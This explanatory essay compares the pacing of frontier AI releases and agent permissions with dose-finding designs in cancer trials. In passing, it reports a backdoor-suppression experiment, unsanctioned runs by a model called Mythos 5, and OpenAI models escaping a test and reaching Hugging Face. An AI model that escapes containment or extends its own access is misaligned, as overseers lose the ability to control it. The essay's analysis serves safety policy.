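Most time limits in safety frameworks set the longest time allowed between checks, whereas a trial's observation window sets the shortest time allowed between doses. Anthropic's old six-month trigger for a full assessment and its current requirement for a risk report every three to six months are both limits of the first kind.

Calendar triggers can catch gains that arrive without a new training run, but they don't set a minimum wait between releases. At Google's autumn pace, a company could release about 11 models in six months. The separate analysis that Anthropic requires for a significantly more capable model doesn't set a minimum wait either.

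### Anthropic's 14-day wait

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic adopted a minimum wait of 14 days between training any model that advances the frontier and using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026) reports that safety research may continue during the wait if Anthropic considers the model safe for internal use. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company may lengthen the wait later. Amodei proposes an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, which a qualified agency could extend substantially.

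The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models, and it is a weak observation window. If harms take 60 days to surface on average, 21% of them would surface within 14 days, 63% within 60 days and 78% within 90 days. Those figures assume normal use from the first day, as in a drug trial, where observation starts when a volunteer takes the drug. Anthropic's wait starts when training ends, when few people are using the model. The commitment, as Häggström (2026) quotes it in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, also fixes the number of days without specifying a test result or incident that would extend the wait.

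How much a waiting period slows AI progress depends on what researchers do during it. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In the model, a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are modest because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly less capable.

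Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, projects the delays to earlier milestones. A 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay them by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. He stresses that these medians are highly uncertain. Both sets of figures come from the same research group's modelling, so their rough agreement is weak confirmation.

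### Longer waits and their price

Part of the case for longer intervals comes from Amodei, who argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention has time to keep up. Gould and Bostock point out that he hoped to gain "even an extra year or two", far more than 14 or 60 days per model would provide. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and he would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible while the US seeks an agreement with China.

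Häggström goes further and wants companies to stop even if their rivals don't. He calculates that if six more generations of models led to an AI that Anthropic could no longer control, six waits of 14 days would delay that AI by 84 days. This holds only if there is no progress during the waits. If research continues with older models, as Gould and Bostock assume, the delay would be shorter, which strengthens his complaint that the wait is too short.

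Delay can also do harm. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, each month of delay means more deaths. This argument applies much more strongly to holding back a finished model than to the 14-day wait, because hospitals and laboratories can use the new model during the wait. The wait can still postpone later models and any cures they would have helped find.

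The competitive objection is harder to answer for a company acting alone. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". A company with a three-month lead would lose two thirds of it if one wait delayed it by the full 60 days, and a second wait could put a less careful rival ahead. A legal minimum wait would remove much of that disadvantage among American companies, but not against China. Lifland accepts that the US lead is far shorter than the slowdown he wants, so he emphasizes an international deal.

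The exponential arithmetic does not justify extending every wait indefinitely. If harms take an average of 60 days to surface, extending the wait from 14 days to 60 raises the share caught by 42 percentage points, while extending it from 90 to 180 adds only 17. If they take an average of a year, even a 90-day wait misses 78% of them. For harms that slow, a developer would do better to wait weeks before the next step and follow up for months afterwards, as in the SHR-1905 trial. Follow-up protects people only if the developer can still act on a late result, by withdrawing the model or cutting its permissions.

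## Dose-finding models and capability forecasts

Investigators can observe the effects of a dose only after somebody has taken it. Some trial designs also estimate the next dose's risk beforehand by fitting a curve to the results so far. AI developers do something similar when they use small training runs to predict the results of a large one.

### A curve fitted to a few patients

The continual reassessment method, which O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher introduced in 1990, starts with guesses. Before the trial, investigators write down a probability of a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) for each dose, based on animal studies and similar drugs. They then assume that a single number, b, can correct all the guesses at once:

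DLT rate at a dose = (guess for that dose)^b

If b is 1, the investigators' guesses are right. If b is less than 1, every dose is more toxic than they expected, and if it is greater than 1, every dose is safer. Because all the doses share the same b, a result at one dose changes the estimates for all the others.

The investigators also state how plausible each value of b is before they have any data. Real trials usually use a continuous range of values, but three are enough to show the method. Suppose the guessed DLT rates at five doses are 5, 10, 25, 40 and 60%, and the target rate is 25%. Three patients take dose 3, and two have a DLT. If F is the DLT rate at dose 3, the chance of that result is 3F²(1 − F).

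| b | DLT rate at dose 3 | Belief before | Chance of two DLTs in three | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 37.5% | 56% |
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 14.1% | 42% |
| 2 | 6.25% | 25% | 1.1% | 2% |

Each number in the last column is the earlier belief multiplied by the chance beside it, then rescaled so that the three add up to 100%. Averaging the curves with these new weights gives an updated DLT rate for every dose.

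| Dose | Estimated rate before | Estimated rate after | Chance that the true rate is above 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 15% | 0% |
| 2 | 13% | 22% | 56% |
| 3 | 27% | 39% | 56% |
| 4 | 40% | 53% | 98% |
| 5 | 58% | 69% | 100% |

The next cohort gets the dose whose estimate is nearest the target, which is now dose 2. If only one of the three patients had had a DLT, the trial would have stayed at dose 3, and if none had, it would have gone up to dose 4. The estimate for dose 4 rose from 40% to 53% although nobody had taken it. Investigators repeat the calculation after each cohort. As precautions, most trials also start at the lowest dose and never skip an untried one.

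### Limiting the chance of an overdose

The dose nearest the target can still carry too high a risk of overdose. Dose 2 has an estimated rate of 22%, but there is a 56% chance that its true rate exceeds 25%. In 1998, Babb, Rogatko and Zacks addressed this problem with a rule called escalation with overdose control, which picks the highest dose whose chance of exceeding the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) stays under a cap, often 25%. In the example, the next patients would get dose 1. After three patients without a DLT, the trial would stay at dose 3, because dose 4 would still have a 54% chance of being too toxic. A cap of 25% amounts to treating an overdose as three times as bad as an underdose of the same size.

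The Bayesian optimal interval design (BOIN), which Liu and Yuan published in 2015, doesn't fit a curve during escalation. It compares the share of patients who had a DLT at the current dose with two fixed boundaries. For a 30% target, investigators usually treat 18% as clearly too low and 42% as clearly too high. The lower boundary is the share at which the data fit a true rate of 18% exactly as well as one of 30%:

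lower boundary = ln(0.82 / 0.70) / ln((0.30 × 0.82) / (0.18 × 0.70)) = 23.6%

The same calculation with 30% and 42% gives an upper boundary of 35.9%. The whole procedure then fits on a card, as the 3+3 rule does.

| Patients treated at this dose | Go up if DLTs number | Stay | Go down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 or more |
| 6 | 0 or 1 | 2 | 3 or more |
| 9 | 0 to 2 | 3 | 4 or more |

If the first three patients at a dose all have a DLT, the design also abandons that dose and everything above it, because the chance that the dose's true DLT rate exceeds 30% is then over 95%.

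The 3+3 rule is poor at finding the dose with a given target toxicity rate. Suppose four doses have true toxicity rates of 10, 20, 30 and 50%, and the investigators want the 30% dose. If they use the simplest version of the rule, which selects the dose below the one where escalation stopped, they choose the 30% dose 26% of the time. About two times in three, they choose a lower dose or none.

*Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics* simulated eleven designs with a target rate of dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) near 20%. The continual reassessment method, overdose control and BOIN were among the designs that put the most patients on the right dose, and they had a fairly good chance of identifying it. A simple rule with cohorts of five did as well on two of the three toxicity curves, but it enrolled more patients, so a better statistical method can partly make up for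 a smaller sample. All the designs performed poorly when neighbouring doses had similar DLT rates.

AACR reports that investigators still seldom use the newer designs because they are complex, although software has made some of them easier to use. Dosing problems also extend beyond early trials, and the FDA has required further dosing studies for over half of recently approved cancer drugs.

### Predicting a model before training it

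The best-known AI forecast of this kind is in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI trained smaller models by the same methods, with up to 10,000 times less compute, and fitted a curve to their losses:

loss = a × compute^(−k) + c

Here c is the error that no amount of compute removes. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, OpenAI used the curve to predict the model's final loss very accurately.

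Predicting abilities was harder. Using models with up to 1,000 times less compute, OpenAI forecast how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems, which it had sorted into six groups by difficulty. Most of the forecasts were good, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. On another task, which tests whether a model can recognise a sensible bet that happened to lose, earlier models had become worse as they grew, so a curve fitted to their results would have predicted a further decline. GPT-4 instead did very well.

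Outsiders can't train a series of models at that cost, so in 2024 Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto used about 100 public ones. They found that a few underlying factors explained most of the differences in benchmark scores. Model families differed in how efficiently they turned compute into those factors, and an S-shaped curve linked the factors to performance on harder tasks. With these "observational scaling laws" they predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from its scores on simpler tests. This is useful for a finished model, but a developer making a forecast before training has to predict the simpler scores too.

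Later checks were less encouraging. In 2025 Lourie, Hu and Cho reviewed published data on how well pretraining loss predicts task performance, and found that a simple linear law fitted closely in only 39% of cases. The same year Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues forecast that the best agents would solve 87% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, by the start of 2026. The best published score by then was about 81%, so the forecast was fairly close for one made nearly a year ahead.

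Other forecasts underestimated progress. The record on Epoch AI's capability index rose from 147.1 for o3 in April 2025 to 158.6 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, or about 13 points a year. At that rate, the record would have reached 167 or 168 by 11 November 2026, but it stood at 174. The gap equals about half a year of progress, although some of it may come from Epoch refitting the scale.

Forecasts depend on the choice of curve as much as on the data. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in February that forecasts of exponential growth in AI time horizons were fragile, since an S-shaped curve that eventually levels off could fit the same measurements. The horizons have since grown faster, so they have not levelled off yet. But the argument still applies to any dose-finding study, because two curves that match at every tested dose can give very different predictions for the next one.

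### Forecasting the worst answer in a million

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses a problem closer to toxicity, which is how to predict the worst case after release when tests produce no dangerous answers. A developer may test a model on a few thousand requests, while the public sends millions.

The paper's method estimates, for each test request, the probability p that the model would give a dangerous answer, even if no such answer has appeared yet. This probability can be tiny, and researchers can often calculate it from the probabilities that the model assigns to each word. They then look only at the requests with the highest p and use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. In the paper's results, −log p for the worst request falls roughly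 as a power of the number of requests.

Suppose the most dangerous request in 100 has a 1 in 10⁶ chance of producing a harmful answer, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, so it falls by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of requests.

| Requests | Chance of a harmful answer to the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
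| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |
| 1 million | about 1 in 15 |

An ordinary test of 1,000 requests would almost certainly have found nothing. According to the forecast, a million requests will probably include one that works about once in 15 tries, and a user who finds it can repeat it.

Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts held up when the number of requests increased by up to a thousandfold. The forecasts depend on later requests resembling the tested ones, which attackers' requests may not. They can also be made only once the model is finished. In a trial's terms, the method predicts what happens when more people take the same dose, but doesn't estimate the effects of the next dose.

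### The loss record of 2026

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) argues that developers should use pretraining loss as a shared measure for safety standards. It also includes OpenAI's record, which gave outsiders an unusual chance to test extrapolation on the company's own data.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability a model gave to each correct next token in text it had not seen. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These correspond to typical (geometric mean) probabilities of about 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token.

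For METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend.

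The break shows that extrapolating loss by date failed, but not that scaling laws did. GPT-4's forecast related loss to compute, whereas this record relates loss to calendar time. If a trial suddenly raised its doses faster, toxicity plotted by date would also jump, even if the dose–toxicity curve were perfectly accurate. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would largely settle whether the scaling laws failed too.

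gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation of that kind. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research and used a backlog of available compute. Rough arithmetic makes this plausible. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, a fall in loss from 0.90 to 0.76 needs about 30 times as much effective compute. If methods had become three times as efficient in each of the two years, that would account for a factor of nine, and raw compute would have had to grow only a little more than threefold. But this exponent comes from other text and leaves out the error that compute can't remove, so the true multiple could be considerably larger.

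The data may also contain measurement errors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes a concern that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which affects a per-token average. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact and that OpenAI admits its sample of unseen text is small, but he doubts that this explains the acceleration. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss, measured on different data, also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though METR finds the change less distinct.

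The capability indices show no matching break. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long answer, so scores can rise while loss barely moves. On that view, OpenAI's earlier gains came mostly from longer reasoning and its recent ones more from pretraining. Epoch AI had already found that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models on three of four measures. The fourth allows only five attempts at working code and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on those conditions.

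So a developer's choice of measure can determine whether its forecast fails. The forecast also depends on which period the developer uses to estimate how fast loss falls. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months at the 2026 rate, but in nearly three years at the earlier rate.

### Patients, models and missing harms

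The power formula assumes that risk never falls as dose rises. This is a safe assumption for most drugs within the tested range, but it regularly fails for AI models. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the scores that Anthropic used to criticise a limit based on loss alone. GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876 and a capability score of 137, while o3 had a worse loss but scored 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

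Harm can also fall as capability rises, as it did in tests of models newer than Claude Mythos 5. Adding a better-behaved model's results to a fitted dose curve would lower the estimated risk at every capability level, including levels nobody has reached. Those lower estimates would be unjustified if the improvement came from careful training that the next model might not get.

Trials also have several patients at each dose, so investigators can see how much people vary. A developer usually has only one model per level. It can run that model a million times and learn its failure rate almost exactly, but this is like taking a million blood samples from one patient. Models at the same level can vary a lot. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had losses between 0.902 and 0.904, but Faisal reports scores of 127, 142.5 and 149. At 13 points a year, the 22-point gap equals about 1.7 years of progress. *The Case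 Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the same effect in open-weight models. Among reasoning models with equal loss, capability rose about half as fast as the best open models improved, with a 95% interval of 35 to 75%. He isn't sure that this applies to the leading closed models. If it does, even a perfect prediction of a model's loss would leave much of its progress unpredicted.

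The most serious difference is in what the forecast predicts. Investigators in a cancer trial count the toxicities they want to limit. AI forecasters use compute to predict loss and loss to predict a score, and then someone has to judge what harm that score makes possible. Errors accumulate at each step, and there is almost no data for the last one. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. An overdose rule also needs an upper bound on a model's abilities. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, accepts that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but thinks it tends to give only a lower bound.

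### Small models in place of laboratory animals

Before giving a drug to people for the first time, researchers learn some of what they need to know from animal tests. Small AI models seem like a natural equivalent, since they are cheap and developers can run tests on them that would be reckless on a large model.

*Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes requiring leading laboratories to publish small "analog" models. Each would have 0.5 to 5% as many parameters as the large model, train on the same data and learn from the large model's answers. Outside researchers could then develop safety methods on the small model and apply them to the large one. The paper estimates that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost under $93,000.

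The paper cites an experiment in which researchers gave a model with half a billion parameters a hidden trigger that made it misbehave. They found a change to its internal signals that suppressed the behaviour, and transferred the change to models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. This reduced the trigger's success rate in those models from almost every time to less than 5% of the time. The result is good evidence that some remedies transfer, but the larger models were only three and six times as large, and the proposal would require transfer to models 20 to 200 times as large.

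Small models are less useful than animals for finding a dangerous dose. Very high doses in animals can reveal toxicity before a human is at risk, but a small model is always at the low end of the scale and may lack the ability that would make the large model dangerous.

New training methods also make capabilities harder to forecast. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that some methods help little, or even do harm, in small models and become valuable only in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a method improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵, so a developer who extrapolated from the small run would underestimate the large model.

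Animal data can also mislead. AACR explains that many cancer drugs act on receptors that differ between people and animals, so scaling by body weight is unreliable. The safety factor protects against such errors, but it tends to make the first dose too low to help the patient. AI developers have no agreed safety factor for scaling from a small model to a large one.

The analog would also come too late to serve as preclinical evidence. It would appear one to three months after the large model's deployment, whereas animal studies come before the first human dose. Upadhyay and colleagues aim to improve research on safety methods, and they chose the delay so that laboratories could assess dangers before publishing anything. A developer that wanted preclinical evidence could train a small model on the same data before the large run and test it privately, and the $70,000 training cost would hardly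 be an obstacle.

### An overdose rule for a training run

An overdose-control rule would limit the size of a training run according to the chance that the result is too dangerous. It would need these inputs:

| Input | In a cancer trial | For a training run |
|---|---|---|
| A dose known in advance | Milligrams | Planned compute, plus an estimate of gains from new methods |
| A limiting event | A DLT, defined in the protocol | Legal definitions of severe incidents, but no shared list of milder events that block a run |
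| A tolerable rate | Often 20 to 33% of patients | None published by the developers discussed here |
| A curve from dose to harm | Prior guesses, corrected after each cohort | Good from compute to loss, uneven from loss to ability, missing from ability to harm |
| Results with a known denominator | Every treated patient | A few cases, such as nine unsanctioned runs out of 43 for Mythos 5 |
| A cap on the chance of overdose | Often 25% | None |

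A developer could build a partial version today by forecasting a dangerous ability instead of harm. Suppose it decides that a model with a cybersecurity score of 180 would need safeguards the developer doesn't have. It forecasts that a run with four times the effective compute of the last one will score 174, with a standard error of 5 points, and that a tenfold run will score 178, with a standard error of 7. If the errors follow a bell curve, the fourfold run has a 12% chance of reaching 180 and the tenfold run has a 39% chance. A 25% cap on that chance would allow only the fourfold run.

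That cap suits cancer patients, but a rule that protects outsiders would need a much lower one. With a cap of 1%, the developer could train only a model with a forecast of 168 or less, so the fourfold run would also have to wait. Halving the standard error would raise the limit to 174 and allow that run. The rule would therefore reward a developer for forecasting well, provided someone else checked its stated standard errors against its past forecasts. A company that reports a standard error of 2.5 after missing its last three forecasts by 6 points each should have to use the larger figure.

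## Raising several quantities at once, as in drug-combination trials

An overdose rule of this kind limits one quantity, the size of the next training run, but developers usually raise several together. Extra compute makes a model more capable, people give a more capable model more permissions, and a launch often brings more users. When Anthropic opened Claude Fable 5 to everyone in June 2026, a newer model and a much larger audience arrived on the same day. If harm follows two such changes, investigators may not be able to tell which one caused it, and the changes together may do damage that neither would do alone.

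Cancer researchers face the same difficulty when they combine drugs. *Combining targeted therapy and immune checkpoint inhibitors* describes a melanoma trial in which six patients took a full dose of vemurafenib for a month and then added ipilimumab at its approved dose. Within five weeks of the first ipilimumab dose, four of the six had a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) of the liver. The next cohort took a quarter less vemurafenib but also had liver damage, and the investigators stopped the trial. The damage was reversible.

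### Which combination is riskier?

With one drug, investigators can assume that each dose is at least as toxic as the one below it. With two drugs, that assumption settles only some of the comparisons. Wages (2018) presented a breast cancer trial with the smallest possible grid, which combines 3 or 5 mg of entinostat with 800 or 1,000 mg of capecitabine per square metre of body surface. The lowest pair must be the safest and the highest pair the most toxic. But nobody knows beforehand whether 3 mg with 1,000 is worse than 5 mg with 800, so there are two possible orderings from safest to most toxic:

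- 3 with 800, 3 with 1,000, 5 with 800, 5 with 1,000
- 3 with 800, 5 with 800, 3 with 1,000, 5 with 1,000

Statisticians call this a partial ordering, because they know the order of some combinations but not all. *Applying the Partial Order Continual Reassessment Method to High‐Dimensional Treatment Combinations* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the number of possible complete orderings rises steeply with the size of the grid.

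| Grid | Combinations | Possible orderings |
|---|---|---|
| Two drugs, two levels each | 4 | 2 |
| Two drugs, three levels each | 9 | 42 |
| Three drugs, two levels each | 8 | 48 |
| Two drugs, four levels each | 16 | 24,024 |

For two drugs, a short formula gives the number of possible orderings. Each combination gets a score of one, plus one for every combination that has more of one drug and the same amount of the other. On the three-by-three grid the scores are 5, 4, 3, 4, 3, 2, 3, 2 and 1, and their product is 8,640. Nine combinations can be arranged in 362,880 ways, and dividing that by 8,640 gives 42 possible orderings. If a developer raised compute, capability, permissions and breadth of release, with only two levels of each, there would be 1,680,384 possible orderings of risk.

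### A boundary instead of a single maximum

A combination trial may have no single maximum tolerated dose (MTD), because several combinations can be at the limit of what patients tolerate, each with more of one drug and less of the other. *A clinical phase I dose-finding design with adaptive shrinking boundaries* draws this limit as a contour line joining combinations with equal rates of dose-limiting toxicity (DLT). *A comparison of model-free phase I dose escalation designs* (Barnett, George and colleagues, 2024) gives the results of a real trial of neratinib and temsirolimus, which tested 12 of 16 combinations on 60 patients. The trial found two MTDs, 160 mg of neratinib with 50 mg of temsirolimus and 200 mg with 25 mg.

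AI developers already use a simple boundary of this type for permissions. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) says that an agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. The rule resembles Simon Willison's lethal trifecta, but also covers agents that can do damage without sending data out. The three properties form a grid of eight combinations, and the rule forbids only one. It sets the same boundary for every model, although a stronger model may need a tighter one.

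### How trials move through the grid

The partial-order continual reassessment method reduces the grid of dose combinations to a single ordering by toxicity. Investigators list some plausible orderings and fit the single-drug method along each of them. They then choose the ordering that best explains the results so far, and give the next cohort the combination whose estimated DLT rate under that ordering is nearest the target.

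Suppose the investigators in the breast cancer trial expect a DLT rate of 20% at the second-safest combination and 35% at the third-safest. Three patients take 3 mg with 1,000 and two have a DLT. Three others take 5 mg with 800 and none has a DLT. If 3 mg with 1,000 is the more toxic pair, the chance of these results is 3 × 0.35² × 0.65 × 0.80³, or 12.2%. If it is the less toxic pair, the chance is 3 × 0.20² × 0.80 × 0.65³, or 2.6%. Investigators who began with even odds would now be 82% sure that 3 mg with 1,000 is more toxic. The full method also corrects the guessed rates as results come in.

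Other designs fit a surface to the whole grid. A copula is a formula that joins two separate risks into one. If p and q are the DLT rates of the two drugs when given alone and γ is a positive number for how they interact, the copula model is

DLT rate together = 1 − [(1 − p)^(−γ) + (1 − q)^(−γ) − 1]^(−1/γ)

If each drug alone harms 10% of patients, this gives nearly 19% when γ is close to zero, which is what two unrelated risks would produce. As γ grows, the rate falls towards 10%. In this form, then, the model can't represent two drugs that are mild alone and very toxic together, unless investigators also raise their estimates of p and q. A logistic model with an interaction term can. If a and b are the doses,

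log odds of a DLT = β₀ + β₁a + β₂b + β₃ab

where β₃ measures how much worse each drug makes the other.

In *Evaluation of Phase I Clinical Trial Designs for Combinational Agents* (Wang, Sayour and Lee, 2021), copula trials begin by climbing one edge of the grid and then the other, until each edge has produced a toxicity. Logistic trials climb the diagonal, raising both drugs at once, until the first toxicity. After that, both designs let investigators raise one drug at a time, or raise one while lowering the other.

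In combination BOIN, investigators compare the share of patients with a DLT at the current combination against the same fixed boundaries as in the single-drug version, without modelling a toxicity surface. If the share is low enough, they raise the dose of one drug, choosing whichever next combination is more likely to have a DLT rate near the target. If they have tried neither, they choose at random.

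Investigators using the waterfall design look for the whole boundary by splitting the grid into a series of single-drug trials. They first raise drug A to its highest level with drug B at its lowest, and then raise drug B. The point at which they have to stop determines the next trial, in which they use one level less of drug A and raise drug B again. *An overview of the BOIN design and its current extensions* notes that finding a boundary takes more patients than finding one combination.

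Two simulation studies measured how often each design finds a combination with exactly the target toxicity rate of 30%. Wang and colleagues used 60 patients and 15 invented toxicity patterns on grids of 15 or 16 combinations. Barnett and colleagues used 36 patients and 13 patterns on a three-by-three grid.

| Design | Correct with 60 patients, worst to best pattern | Correct with 36 patients, average |
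|---|---|---|
| Partial-order continual reassessment | 46–78% | 32% |
| Copula | 10–90% | Not tested |
| Logistic with interaction | 15–76% | 40% (a different version) |
| Logistic without interaction | Not tested | 48% |
| Combination BOIN | 37–75% | 40% |
| Waterfall | Not tested | 32% |

Even a benchmark with complete information about every patient averaged only 55% in the smaller study. The waterfall design's score is somewhat unfair, because the design is meant to find a boundary but was scored on choosing a single combination. The waterfall design also exposed the fewest patients to overly toxic combinations, about five per trial.

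Wang and colleagues recommend the partial-order method, but Barnett and colleagues found that it recommended an overly toxic combination in 37% of trials. Differences in sample size and tuning probably explain part of this disagreement, and the choice of orderings also matters. In a simulated three-drug trial with 60 patients, Chen and colleagues got the right answer 52 to 54% of the time with well-chosen orderings and 45% with badly chosen ones. When they used only wrong orderings in one pattern, accuracy stayed near 20% however many patients they added.

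### A grid for an AI agent

Suppose a developer has three models and three sets of permissions, and tolerates up to a 5% chance that a month-long pilot in one organisation produces a limiting event. Each cell of this invented grid gives that chance for one combination of model and permissions.

| Model | Reads files in a sealed environment | Can change company systems | Acts alone on the open internet |
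|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1% | 20% | 60% |
| Medium | 1% | 4% | 20% |
| Weak | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Strong models and wide permissions are each harmless alone but dangerous together. Three combinations lie on the boundary of what is tolerable: a strong model in a sealed environment, a medium model with access to company systems, and a weak model with access to the internet.

Suppose the developer runs ten independent pilots in a cell and moves on only if none has a limiting event. A cell with a 1% event rate passes 90% of the time, one with a 4% rate passes 66%, and one with a 20% rate passes 11%. The developer's chance of reaching the 60% cell therefore depends on which cells it tests on the way.

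| Route | Stages before the most dangerous cell | Chance of reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| Raise both quantities together | 2 | 60% |
| Test each quantity alone, then combine the highest levels | 5 | about 60% |
| Raise one quantity at a time from the current cell | 4 | at most 8% |

Testing each quantity alone takes the longest and is no safer than raising both together, because the pilots never include a cell where the two interact. Raising one quantity at a time from the current cell works much better. Any such route first passes through a 20% cell, where the developer will probably see a limiting event and know which change preceded it.

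Raising quantities one at a time takes longer than raising them together. For two quantities raised by two levels each, the developer needs four stages instead of two. That means four months instead of two if each stage lasts a month, or almost a year instead of six months with a 90-day observation window. Four quantities raised by two levels each would need eight stages instead of two.

Running stages in parallel would recover some of that time. *Seamless monotherapy-combination phase I dose-escalation model-based design* (Daniells, Jaki and colleagues, 2025) proposes escalating a drug alone and in combination side by side, with both sets of results guiding the combination doses. A developer could similarly test its newest model in the sealed environment while the previous one gets access to company systems. New models could still come out as often, but each would wait longer for its full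 permissions.

### The case for diagonal moves

Many combination designs forbid diagonal moves, which raise the doses of both drugs in one step. In practice, investigators are often stricter, raising the dose of only one drug and holding the others fixed. Wang and colleagues cite a review of 543 papers on combination trials, 381 of which used this approach.

Sweeting and Mander (2012), in *Escalation strategies for combination therapy Phase I trials*, argue against banning diagonal moves, which raise both drugs at once. They simulated trials of two cancer drugs with six dose levels each. When the investigators' prior estimates were right, trials that allowed diagonal moves reached the target toxicity after about 10 patients on average, compared with 20 for trials that banned them. Trials without diagonal moves also tended to raise one drug nearly to its limit while the other stayed at its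 lowest level, so they rarely tested some of the tolerable combinations. However, 24% of patients received too high a dose when diagonal moves were allowed, compared with 16% when they were banned.

That trade can make sense for cancer patients, since an ineffective dose also harms them, but outsiders lose little if an AI agent spends an extra month with too few permissions. Sweeting and Mander suggest that researchers who worry about overdosing should use a finer grid of doses. A developer can easily add intermediate levels of permissions, but it can't produce a model halfway between two others on demand.

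### No new model and new permissions in the same step

As a release policy, the ban on diagonal moves would stop a developer from introducing a new model and new permissions in the same step. The policy is easy to state and an outsider can check it, but it has a serious gap. An operator could give the weak model access to the open internet over three stages, then replace it with the strong model. Each step changes only one quantity, but the last one goes from a 1% cell straight to the 60% cell. This happens whenever an upgrade keeps the old model's settings. The melanoma trial similarly changed one drug at a time but went from no ipilimumab to a full dose.

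The developer should therefore also drop a new model back at least one level of access, as after any substantial change to an agent. In trial terms, this raises one drug while lowering the other, and partial ordering does not guarantee that the new combination is safer than the old one. In the invented grid, the strong model with access to company systems is far riskier than the weak model on the internet. A more cautious rule is to start each new model at the lowest permissions and raise them from there.

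This is close to the waterfall design, with capability as drug A and permissions as drug B. Each model gets its own single-drug trial, which sets its permission limit. On the invented grid, the strong model would stay in the sealed environment, the medium model would keep access to company systems, and the weak model could use the internet.

When a model fails at some level, the developer can step down by removing permissions from that model or by giving the same permissions to an older one. *BOIN Designs for Dose Escalation With Selected Dose Combinations* (2026) proposes an option for drug trials that lets investigators step down to combinations no patient has yet received. An AI developer should be more careful, because an untried pairing of model and permissions may behave unexpectedly even if it is lower on one axis. Removing permissions from the same model is safer, since everything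 it can still do is something it could do before.

### Where the grid fits AI badly

A developer can't lower a model's capability for a comparison the way trial investigators can lower a drug dose. To learn what a high dose of drug B does with a low dose of drug A, investigators can give the next patient that combination. A developer can only bring back an older model, which differs from the new one in its training and inclinations as well as its ability. If the new model causes a limiting event and the old one didn't under the same permissions, greater ability may not be the reason. The grid still shows that the new model should not have those permissions, but it doesn't show whether the next model of equal ability should have them.

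The axes also affect each other. Compute matters mostly because it raises capability, so a grid that includes both partly counts the same risk twice. A capable model can also extend its own permissions, as OpenAI's models did when they escaped from a test and reached Hugging Face. A step meant to raise only capability may therefore raise actual access too, making it a diagonal move. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take. Developers should therefore place an agent on the grid by the access it actually has.

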